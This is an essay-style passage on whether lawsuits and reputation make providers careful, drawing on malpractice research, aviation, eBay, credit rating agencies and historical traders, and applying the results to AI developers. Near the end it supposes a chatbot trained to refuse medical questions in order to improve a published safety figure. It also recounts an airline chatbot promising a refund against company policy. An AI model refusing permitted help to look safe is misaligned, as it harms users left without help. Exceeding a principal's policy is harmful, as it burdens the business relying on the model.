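Opacity still hinders claimants under strict liability, because they have to prove causation. If a doctor consulted a chatbot, two colleagues and a textbook before choosing the wrong drug, it may be unclear whether the chatbot made any difference. In product cases, the claimant must also prove a defect. Where courts decide this by weighing a design's risks against its utility, they have to examine alternative designs and their costs, which is much of the work that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

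Liability can also affect how much care victims take. Shavell lists a wrong operation on an anaesthetised patient among the accidents that victims can do little to prevent, though he concedes that the patient could have hired another surgeon to watch. Chatbot users can often do more, such as reading a medicine's label before following the chatbot's advice on a dose. If the developer had to compensate them fully however careless they were, they would have less reason to check, at least for losses that money can repair. Many legal systems therefore reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims. But to decide how careful the victim should have been, a court generally has to consider what precautions the provider could have taken, which again requires information about the provider.

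### Unmeasured harms and uncertain standards

Penalties can also push effort in the wrong direction. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same effort, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to offer weak incentives or none.

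Penalties have the same effect. Suppose the hospital has a safety team with 1,000 hours to spend each year. An hour spent on anaesthetic safety prevents $60 of harm, all of which the hospital would otherwise have to pay for. An hour spent checking whether patients need their operations prevents $200 of harm, but patients never find out that an operation was unnecessary, so the check saves the hospital nothing. A hospital that cares only about liability will put the whole team on anaesthetic safety and prevent $60,000 of harm. With no liability, a conscientious hospital might divide the hours equally and prevent $130,000 of harm.

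Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the harm itself is hidden. It can encourage a driver to check the mirror, even though nobody observes the glances, because a crash is visible. Higher damages for anaesthetic accidents would only strengthen the incentive to focus on preventing those accidents instead of avoiding unnecessary operations. A developer might concentrate on preventing spectacular failures and do too little to prevent poor advice that its users never recognise. The distortion is smaller where the same effort prevents both visible and hidden harm. For example, a surgeon who is less rushed may operate better and be more willing to advise against surgery.

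Shavell notes that uncertainty about the legal standard can make it profitable to take more than due care, because courts may wrongly find a careful provider negligent. Suppose that the hospital has bought the monitoring, but courts would still find it negligent after 30% of the remaining accidents. Its expected liability is 30% of $40,000, or $12,000 a year. For $8,000 a year, it could order extra tests that prevent no accidents but make the hospital look more diligent in its records, reducing mistaken findings to 5% of accidents. Its expected liability would fall to $2,000, so it would save $2,000 a year after paying for the tests.

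Uncertainty can also make providers less careful, if they expect courts to overlook carelessness or to blame them whatever they do. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care (2020)* argues that liability will not improve physicians' behaviour, and may worsen it, unless they believe that good care avoids lawsuits. Strict liability removes the incentive to look careful, because looking careful is no defence. Courts can still misjudge the amount of harm, but Weil thinks this matters less as long as awards that are too high and too low average out, because the expected liability then stays about right.

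### Whether people and firms calculate

The main objection to this account is that people do not decide how careful to be by multiplying probabilities by damages. In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012) tested whether the threat of a lawsuit affects people's choices. They asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to take various risks, such as letting house guests use a boat without giving them life jackets. Each student was randomly assigned one of four versions of the survey. One said there would be no legal consequences, one described a possible criminal fine, one described a possible lawsuit in which the student might have to pay for any injury, and one did not mention the law. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect.

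This result counts against the theory, but it is limited evidence about hospitals or AI companies. The students predicted their own behaviour in imaginary situations, without being told how likely a lawsuit was. The wording may also have affected the result. The legal scholar John Goldberg, reviewing the study for Jotwell in 2013, pointed out that students given the lawsuit version read that there were no "laws or rules against" the conduct. They may have concluded that it was acceptable as long as they paid for any damage, whereas under actual negligence law, careless conduct is wrong.

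If Goldberg is right, lawsuits may deter people partly by marking conduct as wrong, which the calculation leaves out. People also often have moral reasons to do what the law requires anyway, as another review on Jotwell points out. This would favour negligence over strict liability, which makes careful and careless providers alike pay for the harm they cause.

Experiments with real money suggest that people may respond to liability in ways its designers did not intend. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) studied how over 200 participants behaved when liability was shared among a group. Some were as likely to harm others under shared liability as under none, and shared liability could encourage them to act with as many other wrongdoers as possible. Such behavior can be rational. If five parties split the damages equally regardless of what each did, the hospital's monitoring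 would again save it only $12,000.

Firms are more likely than law students to calculate what a lawsuit could cost them, because they have budgets, lawyers and often insurers who price the risk. But the person who decides to skip a precaution may not be the one who pays for the lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell warn that punitive damages against a company often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. A manager who expects to change jobs before any claim succeeds may save the $40,000 even when the company would be better off spending it. Field studies have not settled how much liability changes behavior. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) found conclusive evidence on whether liability deters in only one of the areas of law it covered.

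Defenders of the theory can reply that it only has to predict a tendency. Becker denied that his approach assumed perfect knowledge or instant calculation, and a hospital that merely becomes more careful when lawsuits become more common behaves as he would predict. This reply supports the theory's general claim better than its exact formulas. The legal scholar Schwartz thinks liability affects behaviour too imprecisely for economists' fine adjustments to the rules to make much practical difference.

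The damages multiplier is especially prone to error because it assumes that a one-in-five chance of paying $50 million deters a provider as much as the certainty of paying $10 million. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment affects offenders more than its size. If providers respond the same way, the uncertain $50 million award will deter them less than the certain $10 million one, but if they dislike risk, it will deter them more. Helping more victims bring successful claims avoids having to guess how providers respond to risk.

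## What lawsuits have done in medicine and aviation

Economists expect hospitals to take more care when they have to pay for their accidents. American medicine is a good place to test this because patients have sued doctors for decades and states have changed the rules at different times. Researchers have found that doctors respond to the law, but they have found much less evidence that lawsuits make patients safer. Small-aircraft accidents fell after Congress protected manufacturers from some lawsuits.

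### Which injured patients sue

Liability rewards care only if careless doctors face more claims than careful ones. As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) tested how closely claims follow negligence. They matched the medical records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers of the records found that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.5% of negligently injured patients filed claims.

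This estimate is imprecise because it is based on eight claims, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.2%. Even at the top of that range, about 97% of these patients never filed a claim. The statewide totals of 3,570 claims and an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries imply a higher rate, but they overstate how often negligence leads to a claim, because most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries.

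In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians read 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judged whether a medical error had injured the patient. They found no error in 37% of the claims. Patients received money in 73% of the claims that involved an injury from error and in 28% of those with an injury but no error. The chance of payment rose steadily with the strength of the evidence of error, from 19% when the reviewers saw little or none to 84% when they were virtually certain.

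The main weakness is that the reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgment. They also agreed only moderately with one another about errors, and least about missed or delayed diagnoses. Still, the results suggest that insurers and courts judge the claims they receive fairly well; the larger problem is how few they receive.

The two studies cover different places and years, but combining them gives a rough idea of the financial incentive. If 1.5% of negligently injured patients claim and 73% of those receive money, about 1.1% of negligent injuries lead to payment. Courts would have to multiply damages by about 90 to make up for the injuries that go unpaid. Without that multiplier, the hospital in the earlier example would save only about $670 a year in expected liability by buying monitoring that prevents $60,000 of harm. The real saving would probably be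 larger, because patients with severe injuries seem more likely to sue. About 80% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed involved death or a significant or major disability.

Opacity helps explain why claims and errors match so poorly. Studdert and colleagues think that patients and their lawyers may struggle to find out what happened before they start a claim, because much of the information emerges only through the investigations and expert opinions that follow. Some patients therefore sue over injuries that no error caused, while others presumably never sue because they don't suspect an error.

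### Defensive medicine

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order an unnecessary test or refuse to perform a risky operation that the patient needs. Both are forms of defensive medicine, meaning treatment decisions that protect the doctor from liability without benefiting the patient. They show that doctors respond to legal risk, but also that this response can make care worse.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared the effects of different state malpractice laws on all elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the public insurance programme, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered medical spending by 5 to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. If patients did as well with less treatment, some of the earlier treatment was probably unnecessary. But the result covers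 only elderly heart patients, and deaths and complications are a crude measure of how well they recovered.

Later research is more mixed. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews over a hundred findings on laws that limit malpractice liability. The most studied of these laws cap non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that the caps reduce many kinds of treatment without generally making outcomes worse, and infer that some of that treatment was defensive. But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, which are supposed to be the classic example of defensive medicine. For intensive childbirth procedures such as caesareans, ten results showed a decrease after reforms, ten an increase and thirty no detectable change. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported the research,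 and hospitals have an interest in lower liability, though the review also reports results that count against the caps.

Caps on damages could even raise spending. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* points out that doctors who fear lawsuits less may accept high-risk patients they would otherwise avoid. Fear of lawsuits may also restrain doctors who earn money from risky procedures, in which case liability would be reducing overtreatment.

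### Hospitals whose patients could not sue

Caps leave patients with some right to sue. The nearest thing to care without liability is the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty members could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their relatives could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences to estimate the effect of legal immunity. Removing the possibility of a lawsuit reduced inpatient spending by 5%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*.

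Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits reduced diagnostic procedures. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Frakes and Gruber's separate study of births found that immunity increased caesareans but found no evidence that it affected the health outcomes measured. If lawsuits were the main thing keeping obstetricians careful, those outcomes should have been noticeably worse under immunity.

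The main difficulty is that military hospitals differ from civilian ones in other ways. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found notably better childbirth outcomes in care away from military bases. Comparing service members with relatives in the same hospital avoids part of this problem, but a doctor who treats both groups may follow the same habits with each, which would make immunity look less important than it is. Military doctors also still have superiors, colleagues and licences to worry about, so immunity does not free them from all consequences.

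### Whether liability makes care safer

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater legal risk is associated with better care. Most of the studies found no association.

| Outcome | Studies | No association | Limited or partial evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
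| Deaths outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The studies were too different for Mello and colleagues to combine them into one estimate, and counting how many found an effect can mislead. Suppose that liability did save lives, but each study had only a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Three-quarters of the studies would then find no effect, which is the proportion in the row on deaths. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, objects that in all but one of the studies of liability-reducing reforms, the estimates were consistent with weaker liability making care worse. This is a fair warning against treating a null result as proof of no effect, but imprecise estimates are consistent with many possibilities, including no effect.

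Needleman prefers Zabinski and Black's study, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They used hospital records from 31 states, five of which introduced caps on non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005. They compared how preventable injuries changed in those five states and in the other 26, and attributed roughly the difference to the caps. They combined 22 measures of patient safety because each kind of injury is too rare to give a clear answer alone. According to Needleman, who used a 2020 version of the study, preventable injuries rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%.

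The rise included both injuries likely to lead to a lawsuit, such as objects left inside patients after surgery, and injuries unlikely to lead to one, such as infections from intravenous lines. Black told Relias Media that hospitals may become less willing to invest in safety when their liability falls. That would explain why both kinds of injury increased. He also suggested that doctors may attempt riskier procedures, in which case some of the extra injuries may not be due to carelessness.

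Only five states adopted caps, so something else that changed in those states could have caused the rise. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing an earlier draft for Jotwell, notes that Zabinski and Black accept this possibility. She also notes that their measures rely on billing records, which miss many injuries. The draft gave a range of 10 to 15%, so the 16% figure is best treated as approximate.

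Changing what the law requires may have more effect than changing how much a negligent doctor owes. American states have traditionally judged doctors by local customs, but many have moved to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that this change closed 30 to 50% of the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and tests. This is good evidence that doctors respond to liability, though matching national practice does not always improve care.

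*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) uses national hospital discharge records to compare the quality of care before and after states changed their malpractice standards. Care seemed to improve when states began to require more of doctors. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the benefit appeared only in areas where care had been poor, which makes sense because doctors who already met the higher standard had no need to change. Frakes and Jena found no evidence that care got worse when states relaxed their standards or capped damages. Perhaps doctors who have learned a better practice keep it when the law stops requiring it. The study's main weakness is that discharge records capture only part of the quality of care, so they could miss a gradual decline.

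### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Most patients who die in hospital die of their illness, so a change in carelessness may hardly affect total deaths. Suppose 100 patients die in a hospital each year, five of them because of negligence. If negligent deaths rose by 16%, total deaths would rise from 100 to 100.8, which few studies could detect. Zabinski and Black found no rise in deaths after damage caps. Lakdawalla and Seabury found that liability modestly reduces mortality, and they think the lives saved are probably worth more than the added costs. Most studies that looked for such an effect, however, found none.

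Zabinski and Black found that safety deteriorated gradually after a cap, so a study of the first year might miss most of the change. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that older research rarely corrects for a bias that arises when states adopt reforms at different times. If care is slowly getting worse in a state that capped damages early, comparing it with a state that caps them later will make the later cap look less harmful than it is, because care is deteriorating in both.

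Many studies may also have confused cause and effect. Hospitals with careless doctors attract more lawsuits, so lawsuits can be more common where care is worse even if they improve it. The editorial *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* notes that 21 of the 37 studies in the review measured legal risk at least partly by the number or cost of claims or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because care is poor. Studies of new laws are less prone to this problem. But doctors often know little about their state's law, so even a change in liability may not affect what they do.

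Zabinski and Black found more injuries after states adopted caps, while Frakes and Jena found no deterioration. Zabinski and Black's study was better designed to detect a small, gradual effect on injuries, so it deserves more weight than a simple count of studies would give it, though it is only one study of five states.

### How much lawsuits deter doctors

The evidence supports at most a modest effect of liability. Reducing liability seems to lower spending by a few per cent in some settings, and may raise preventable injuries by roughly 10 to 16%. These estimates come from partial changes in liability, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if nobody could sue a doctor. They are also hard to compare with the much larger effect in the laboratory experiment described earlier, because sellers in that experiment could not break the liability rule.

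Lawsuits alone therefore give limited support to the premise that doctors are reliable because they face consequences. If about 98% of negligent injuries never lead to a claim, something other than lawsuits must explain most of the care doctors take, which could include other penalties as well as conscience.

Medicine most clearly fails two of the six conditions for consequences to work: somebody has to notice the failure, and somebody has to trace it to the provider. Few patients injured by negligence sue. They may not know that a doctor made a mistake, or they may be unable to find a lawyer.

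The penalty is also too weak and too slow. Engstrom notes that insurance usually covers the damages and that a doctor's own claims typically do not affect her premium. Insurance largely ensures that a doctor can pay, but it also removes much of her financial reason to be careful. The claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed took an average of five years from injury to resolution. Litigation costs, including lawyers' fees, came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

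Doctors care about being sued. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, about 31% of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit in their careers, and even insured doctors who are sued lose time and reputation and suffer stress. But a doctor may be unable to prevent the errors that lead to suits. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* argues that medical errors result more from how hospitals organise care than from individual inattention, and that holding hospitals primarily responsible would probably work better. Hospitals can change their staffing and equipment, much as anaesthetists made surgery safer by changing their equipment and routines.

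Another set of reforms suggests that it matters who pays. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full damages from any one defendant, even one who was only slightly at fault. Limits on this rule make it harder for some patients to collect, but Courtemanche and Garuccio found six results in which the limits improved childbirth outcomes, three with no detectable effect and none in which outcomes got worse. One explanation is that defendants have more reason to be careful when what they owe depends on their own share of the fault.

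### Small aircraft

Plane crashes are much harder to miss than medical errors. In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which freed manufacturers from most liability for small aircraft beyond a certain age in order to revive the American industry. If liability had been making manufacturers more careful with these aircraft, accidents should have become more common after the Act.

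Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found the opposite. They used the age limit to compare aircraft whose makers could still be sued with those whose makers were exempt, and found that accidents fell when the exemption applied. They suggest that owners and pilots took more care. Once owners could no longer hope that the manufacturer would pay for part of the loss from a crash, they had more reason to maintain their aircraft and avoid dangerous flights.

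Pilots already risk their lives in a crash, so it may seem odd that money should matter to them. Drivers face a similar risk, and the evidence about them is mixed. Engstrom describes studies of places that replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault compensation, which pays victims regardless of who was to blame. Some studies found a marked increase in deaths after New Zealand and Quebec made this change, while others, using data from American states, found no effect. Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is still plausible for old aircraft, because the condition of an old aircraft depends heavily on its owner's maintenance.

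The manufacturer does not meet the condition of being able to change what it does. It can send owners warnings and repair instructions, but it cannot redesign an aircraft it sold decades ago, and the penalty comes too late to affect the original design. An AI developer has more control over a chatbot that runs on its own servers, because it can alter the model for every user at once. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version.

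The main limitation of the aircraft study is that it cannot show whether liability improves the design of new aircraft. Manufacturers were still liable for each aircraft until it reached the age limit, so they still had a reason to build it safely. The study shows only that removing a manufacturer's liability can reduce accidents when the manufacturer can do little more to prevent them and the user can do a lot.

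## How reputation disciplines providers, and how far it disciplines AI developers

A surgeon who is never sued can still lose business if people hear that she operates badly. Since so few injured patients make a claim, this threat may explain some of the care surgeons take that lawsuits cannot explain. Its strength depends on how much her reputation earns her and who hears about her failures.

### What a good name has to earn

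Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a firm honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers did not value honesty for its own sake. In their model, customers cannot judge quality before they buy, but if the firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and stop trusting it.

Klein and Leffler show that reputation may not keep a firm honest even if every buyer hears when it cheats. Competition can push the price of good work down to what the work costs. A firm that earns nothing extra from honest sales loses nothing when those sales stop, so it does better to cheat once and leave. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality. Honesty pays only if good work sells at a premium and the future premiums the firm would lose are worth more than what it gains by cheating.

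Suppose a clinic could save $30,000 this year by skimping on its work. Its good name earns it a premium of $5,000 a year. The clinic counts next year's money as worth 0.9 of this year's, money two years away as worth 0.81, and so on. If it skimps and everyone finds out within a year, it loses

5,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5,000 × 9 = $45,000

This is more than $30,000, so the clinic stays honest. If failures become known only half the time, the expected loss is $22,500 and the clinic skimps. With these figures, reputation keeps the clinic honest only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds.

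| Situation | Expected loss from skimping | Gain from skimping | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News always spreads within a year | $45,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| News spreads half the time | $22,500 | $30,000 | No |
| News always spreads, but the losses start five years from now | $29,500 | $30,000 | No, narrowly |
| News always spreads within a year, but next year's money counts for only 0.8 | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |
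| News spreads half the time, and inspectors prevent the worst skimping | $22,500 | $20,000 | Yes |

The economist Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar conclusion and worked out how large the premium must be. He had set out the derivation in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). A seller with a good name can "milk" it by cutting quality to the minimum, selling at the old price until buyers catch on, and leaving the market. To make this unattractive, the price p of a product of quality q has to be

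p(q) = c(q) + r · [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where c(q) is the cost of producing that quality, q₀ is the minimum quality, and r is the interest rate between one sale and the next. The part in square brackets is what the seller saves by skimping. For the clinic it is $30,000, and counting next year's money at 0.9 is the same as an interest rate of about 11%, so the premium must be at least $3,333 a year. If failures come to light only half the time, the required premium doubles to $6,667. The harder quality is to detect, the more customers have to pay to keep a seller honest.

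Raising the minimum quality reduces what a seller can gain by using its good name to sell poor work, and so reduces the premium. This is why the clinic in the table's last row is honest even though half its failures stay hidden. Rules and reputation can therefore support each other, though Shapiro notes that a higher minimum hurts customers who would have preferred something cheap.

In Shapiro's model, the premium can last without attracting new firms to compete it away, because newcomers have to sell good work at the price of bad work until they have proved themselves, and the premium only repays that early loss. Klein and Leffler add that firms compete by spending money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising. A firm that has spent heavily on its brand has more to lose, so customers have some reason to take the spending as a sign of reliability.

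These models assume that customers discover a good's quality soon after buying it. Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) finds that good firms still have more customers when buyers judge quality imperfectly, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This result requires that bad work leave customers less satisfied on average. But a patient who recovers well from an unnecessary operation may recommend the surgeon to her friends. Repeat dealing also did little to increase trade in the laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, so personal experience seems to be a weak check on sellers of credence goods.

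### How news reaches strangers

Klein and Leffler assume that every customer hears about every act of cheating. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied what happens when people keep changing partners and may know little about each new one. He proved that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to him personally. One way is contagion, in which a person who has been cheated stops cooperating with others, they stop cooperating in turn, and the breakdown eventually reaches the person who first cheated. The fear of starting such a breakdown keeps people honest, but the arrangement is fragile because one dispute could end honest dealing for everybody.

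Kandori's other main result relies on labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. If a community updates each person's label systematically, it can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone, and a stranger needs to know only the label. Surgeons work under something like this system, because a patient from another city can check whether a surgeon still has her licence.

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily steal them or lie about the sale price. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that agents stayed honest because a merchant who caught one cheating would tell the others, and none of them would hire him. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why merchants who had lost nothing would join in. An agent who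 already has a bad name has less to lose by cheating again, so he is riskier to hire. Merchants therefore avoid him out of self-interest, provided they expect the others to do the same.

Greif's evidence comes largely from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. In one of them Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, complains that his correspondent is ashamed to receive his letters. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn managed to clear his name but had little success in rebuilding his business. If so, gossip harmed him quickly, and the harm largely remained after he was cleared.

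Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates and that this helped. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of single words. For example, Edwards and Ogilvie read one of Abūn's letters as saying that someone accused him in a court of law, while Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could refer to any place where people gathered.

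Greif also relies on a comparison with Genoa. He calculates that at most 1.8% of the Maghribis' known agents and partners were Muslims, whereas non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3% of the goods that Genoa's merchants traded through agents between 1155 and 1164. This fits his theory, because an outsider who doesn't expect more work from the group has less reason to protect his reputation there. But the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of goods, and merchants might prefer their own community for other reasons, such as a shared language and faith.

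The two sides disagree less about what happened than their tone suggests. Greif says he never denied that the traders used courts, and he credits courts with making dishonesty public and helping to define what counted as dishonest. Both accounts therefore allow for reputation and law working together. The traders knew one another's families and wrote to each other constantly, which makes it harder to draw lessons from them for modern markets.

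### How lawsuits inform reputation

Most customers of a large company learn about its failures from the news, and they usually cannot tell how much a failure reveals about the company. A contaminated batch of medicine might result from bad luck or from years of ignored warnings. The legal scholar Roy Shapira (2016) argues in *Reputation Through Litigation* that the legal system helps people tell the difference. To establish whether a company should pay, lawyers and investigators find out what its managers knew and when. Discovery, the stage at which a party can be made to hand over internal documents, may produce emails that no customer or journalist could otherwise have read.

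In a post about his later book, *Law and Reputation*, Shapira divides the process into stages. Someone has to reveal the bad news, enough people have to hear it, and they have to find it credible. They also have to attribute it to a flaw that is likely to cause trouble again, because otherwise they have no reason to leave. A lawsuit can help at every stage. He examined twenty years of Pulitzer-winning investigative projects and found that the key source was more often than not a legal one, such as court documents.

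Shapira thinks that without such information, reputational penalties are erratic. Customers notice vivid failures more than serious ones, news organisations tend to choose stories that sell, and companies spend money on distraction and scapegoats. As a result, customers sometimes leave good companies and stay with bad ones.

If Shapira is right, a lawsuit can deter a provider by more than the damages alone would. Suppose news of the clinic's skimping has a 50% chance of spreading, and the possibility of litigation raises that chance to 70%. The clinic's expected loss of premium then rises from $22,500 to $31,500, which is enough to keep it honest even if insurance pays all the damages. Shapira uses this point against proposals to abolish product liability wherever market pressure is already strong, since some of that pressure may depend on the lawsuits.

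Companies can often keep damaging information private, however. Shapira says that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and large defendants both gain from quick settlements in which the defendant pays a large sum but discloses little. Arbitration clauses, which require customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, also keep information from the public. His argument rests mainly on case studies, interviews and existing research, so it does not establish how much of reputation's effect comes from the courts. The courts' contribution may be small in medicine, because so few patients sue.

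### Measuring the value of a good name

Online markets make reputation unusually easy to study because every buyer sees the same record. On eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other after each sale, and buyers generally pay before the seller ships anything. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised experiment on an internet reputation system. An established dealer prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own well-regarded name and which to sell under a new name unknown to buyers. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name.

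In the experiment, the same man prepared everything, whereas earlier studies compared different sellers. A seller with excellent ratings may also take better photographs and answer questions faster, so some of the apparent effect of ratings in those studies may have come from these other differences.

An 8.1% premium is a modest bond against cheating. If the dealer sells $10,000 of postcards a year and discounts the future at the same rate as the clinic, his premium is $810 a year, with a present value of about $7,300. If buyers found out that he had stolen the price of a few lots, he would lose more than he gained. But if he planned to retire, he could take a year's payments, ship nothing and come out ahead, at least until the police or eBay intervened.

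Bad ratings had less effect than the theory predicts. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some fairly new sellers one or two negative ratings, and buyers were willing to pay them as much as before. Perhaps buyers already distrusted all new sellers. They may also have missed the negative ratings, because eBay displayed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones and offered no way to search for complaints. A 2004 study by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu supports the second explanation. According to Resnick and colleagues, it found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

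Published records can also change behaviour in harmful ways. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The economist David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. They found that these report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led surgeons to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse.

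Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, each with a 1% chance of dying in surgery, and ten very ill ones, each with a 20% chance. She can expect about three deaths. If she turns away the ten, she can expect about one, so her published death rate falls by about two-thirds although she operates no better. If the ten would each have a 40% chance of dying without surgery, her refusal leads to about two more deaths. States tried to prevent this by adjusting death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the formula omits.

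A scandal at one firm can also hurt firms that were not at fault. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Drivers could not have detected this themselves. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that the scandal also reduced American sales of other German carmakers. Klein and Leffler had noted that when customers cannot tell firms apart, the whole industry bears part of the loss from a bad firm's conduct. The guilty firm is then under too little pressure, and careful firms lose business over failures they could not prevent, but they also gain a reason to expose a careless rival early.

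### Why reputation failed at the credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies sell opinions of how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the leading agencies gave their highest ratings to large numbers of securities built from risky American mortgages, many of which then collapsed. This happened even though a rating agency seems to have almost nothing to lose except its good name, which ought to make it an ideal case for Klein and Leffler's argument.

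The rating agencies had good reputations among investors, but the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Strict ratings could therefore lose an agency business immediately, while lenient ratings would damage its reputation only if the securities failed, which might not happen for years. As long as house prices rose, even borrowers who could not afford their mortgages could refinance or sell, so lenient ratings looked accurate.

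Even investors who had doubts could not easily stop relying on the rating agencies. Financial regulations required many of them to hold highly rated securities, and the main agencies had made similar mistakes, so switching would have achieved little. American courts had also often treated ratings as legally protected opinions, which made it harder for investors to sue and limited what lawsuits could reveal. The agencies drew severe criticism after the crisis but still dominate the market.

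Their failure is consistent with the theory, because the conditions that make reputation work were mostly missing. It also shows that a long record and a valuable brand are poor evidence of reliability when the people who rely on a provider don't pay it.

### Useful models and safe models

An AI developer can have a good reputation for usefulness and a bad one for safety, or the reverse. Customers can judge usefulness fairly well. A programmer who pays for a coding model often finds out the same day whether its code runs, and can give the same task to a competitor's model. If one developer's models get worse, its customers will notice and some will leave. So reputation gives developers a strong reason to make models that perform well on tasks whose results people can check.

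Safety is much harder for customers to judge from experience. Suppose that one conversation in a million leads to serious harm. A user who has a thousand conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a failure that year. Nearly all users could truthfully say that they had never seen the model do anything dangerous. Yet if the model holds a billion conversations a year, it would contribute to about a thousand serious harms, and users would know this only if someone else counted them.

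Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that reputation can matter to developers as much as the law does. A company might protect itself from lawsuits by warning that its chatbot may be wrong, but the warning would make customers trust it less. They suggest that developers earn trust by publishing track records, as American pension plans must do with the past returns of the investments they offer. The developer of an AI travel assistant, for example, could report how often its customers missed their flights.

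This would work well for missed flights, which are common and easy to count, but less well for rare disasters, because a short record without one doesn't show that the risk is low. The surgeons' report cards also suggest that developers would improve whatever figures they had to publish. For example, if a developer's reputation depended on how often its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, it could train the chatbot to refuse medical questions, including those from people with nobody else to ask.

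Customers may also blame the wrong company. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a refund against the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal made the airline honor the promise. The customer knew the airline's name, and the public had little reason to ask who had built the chatbot. A business that loses money this way can complain to its supplier or find another, so the developer may still come under pressure, but only if the business works out that the model was at fault.

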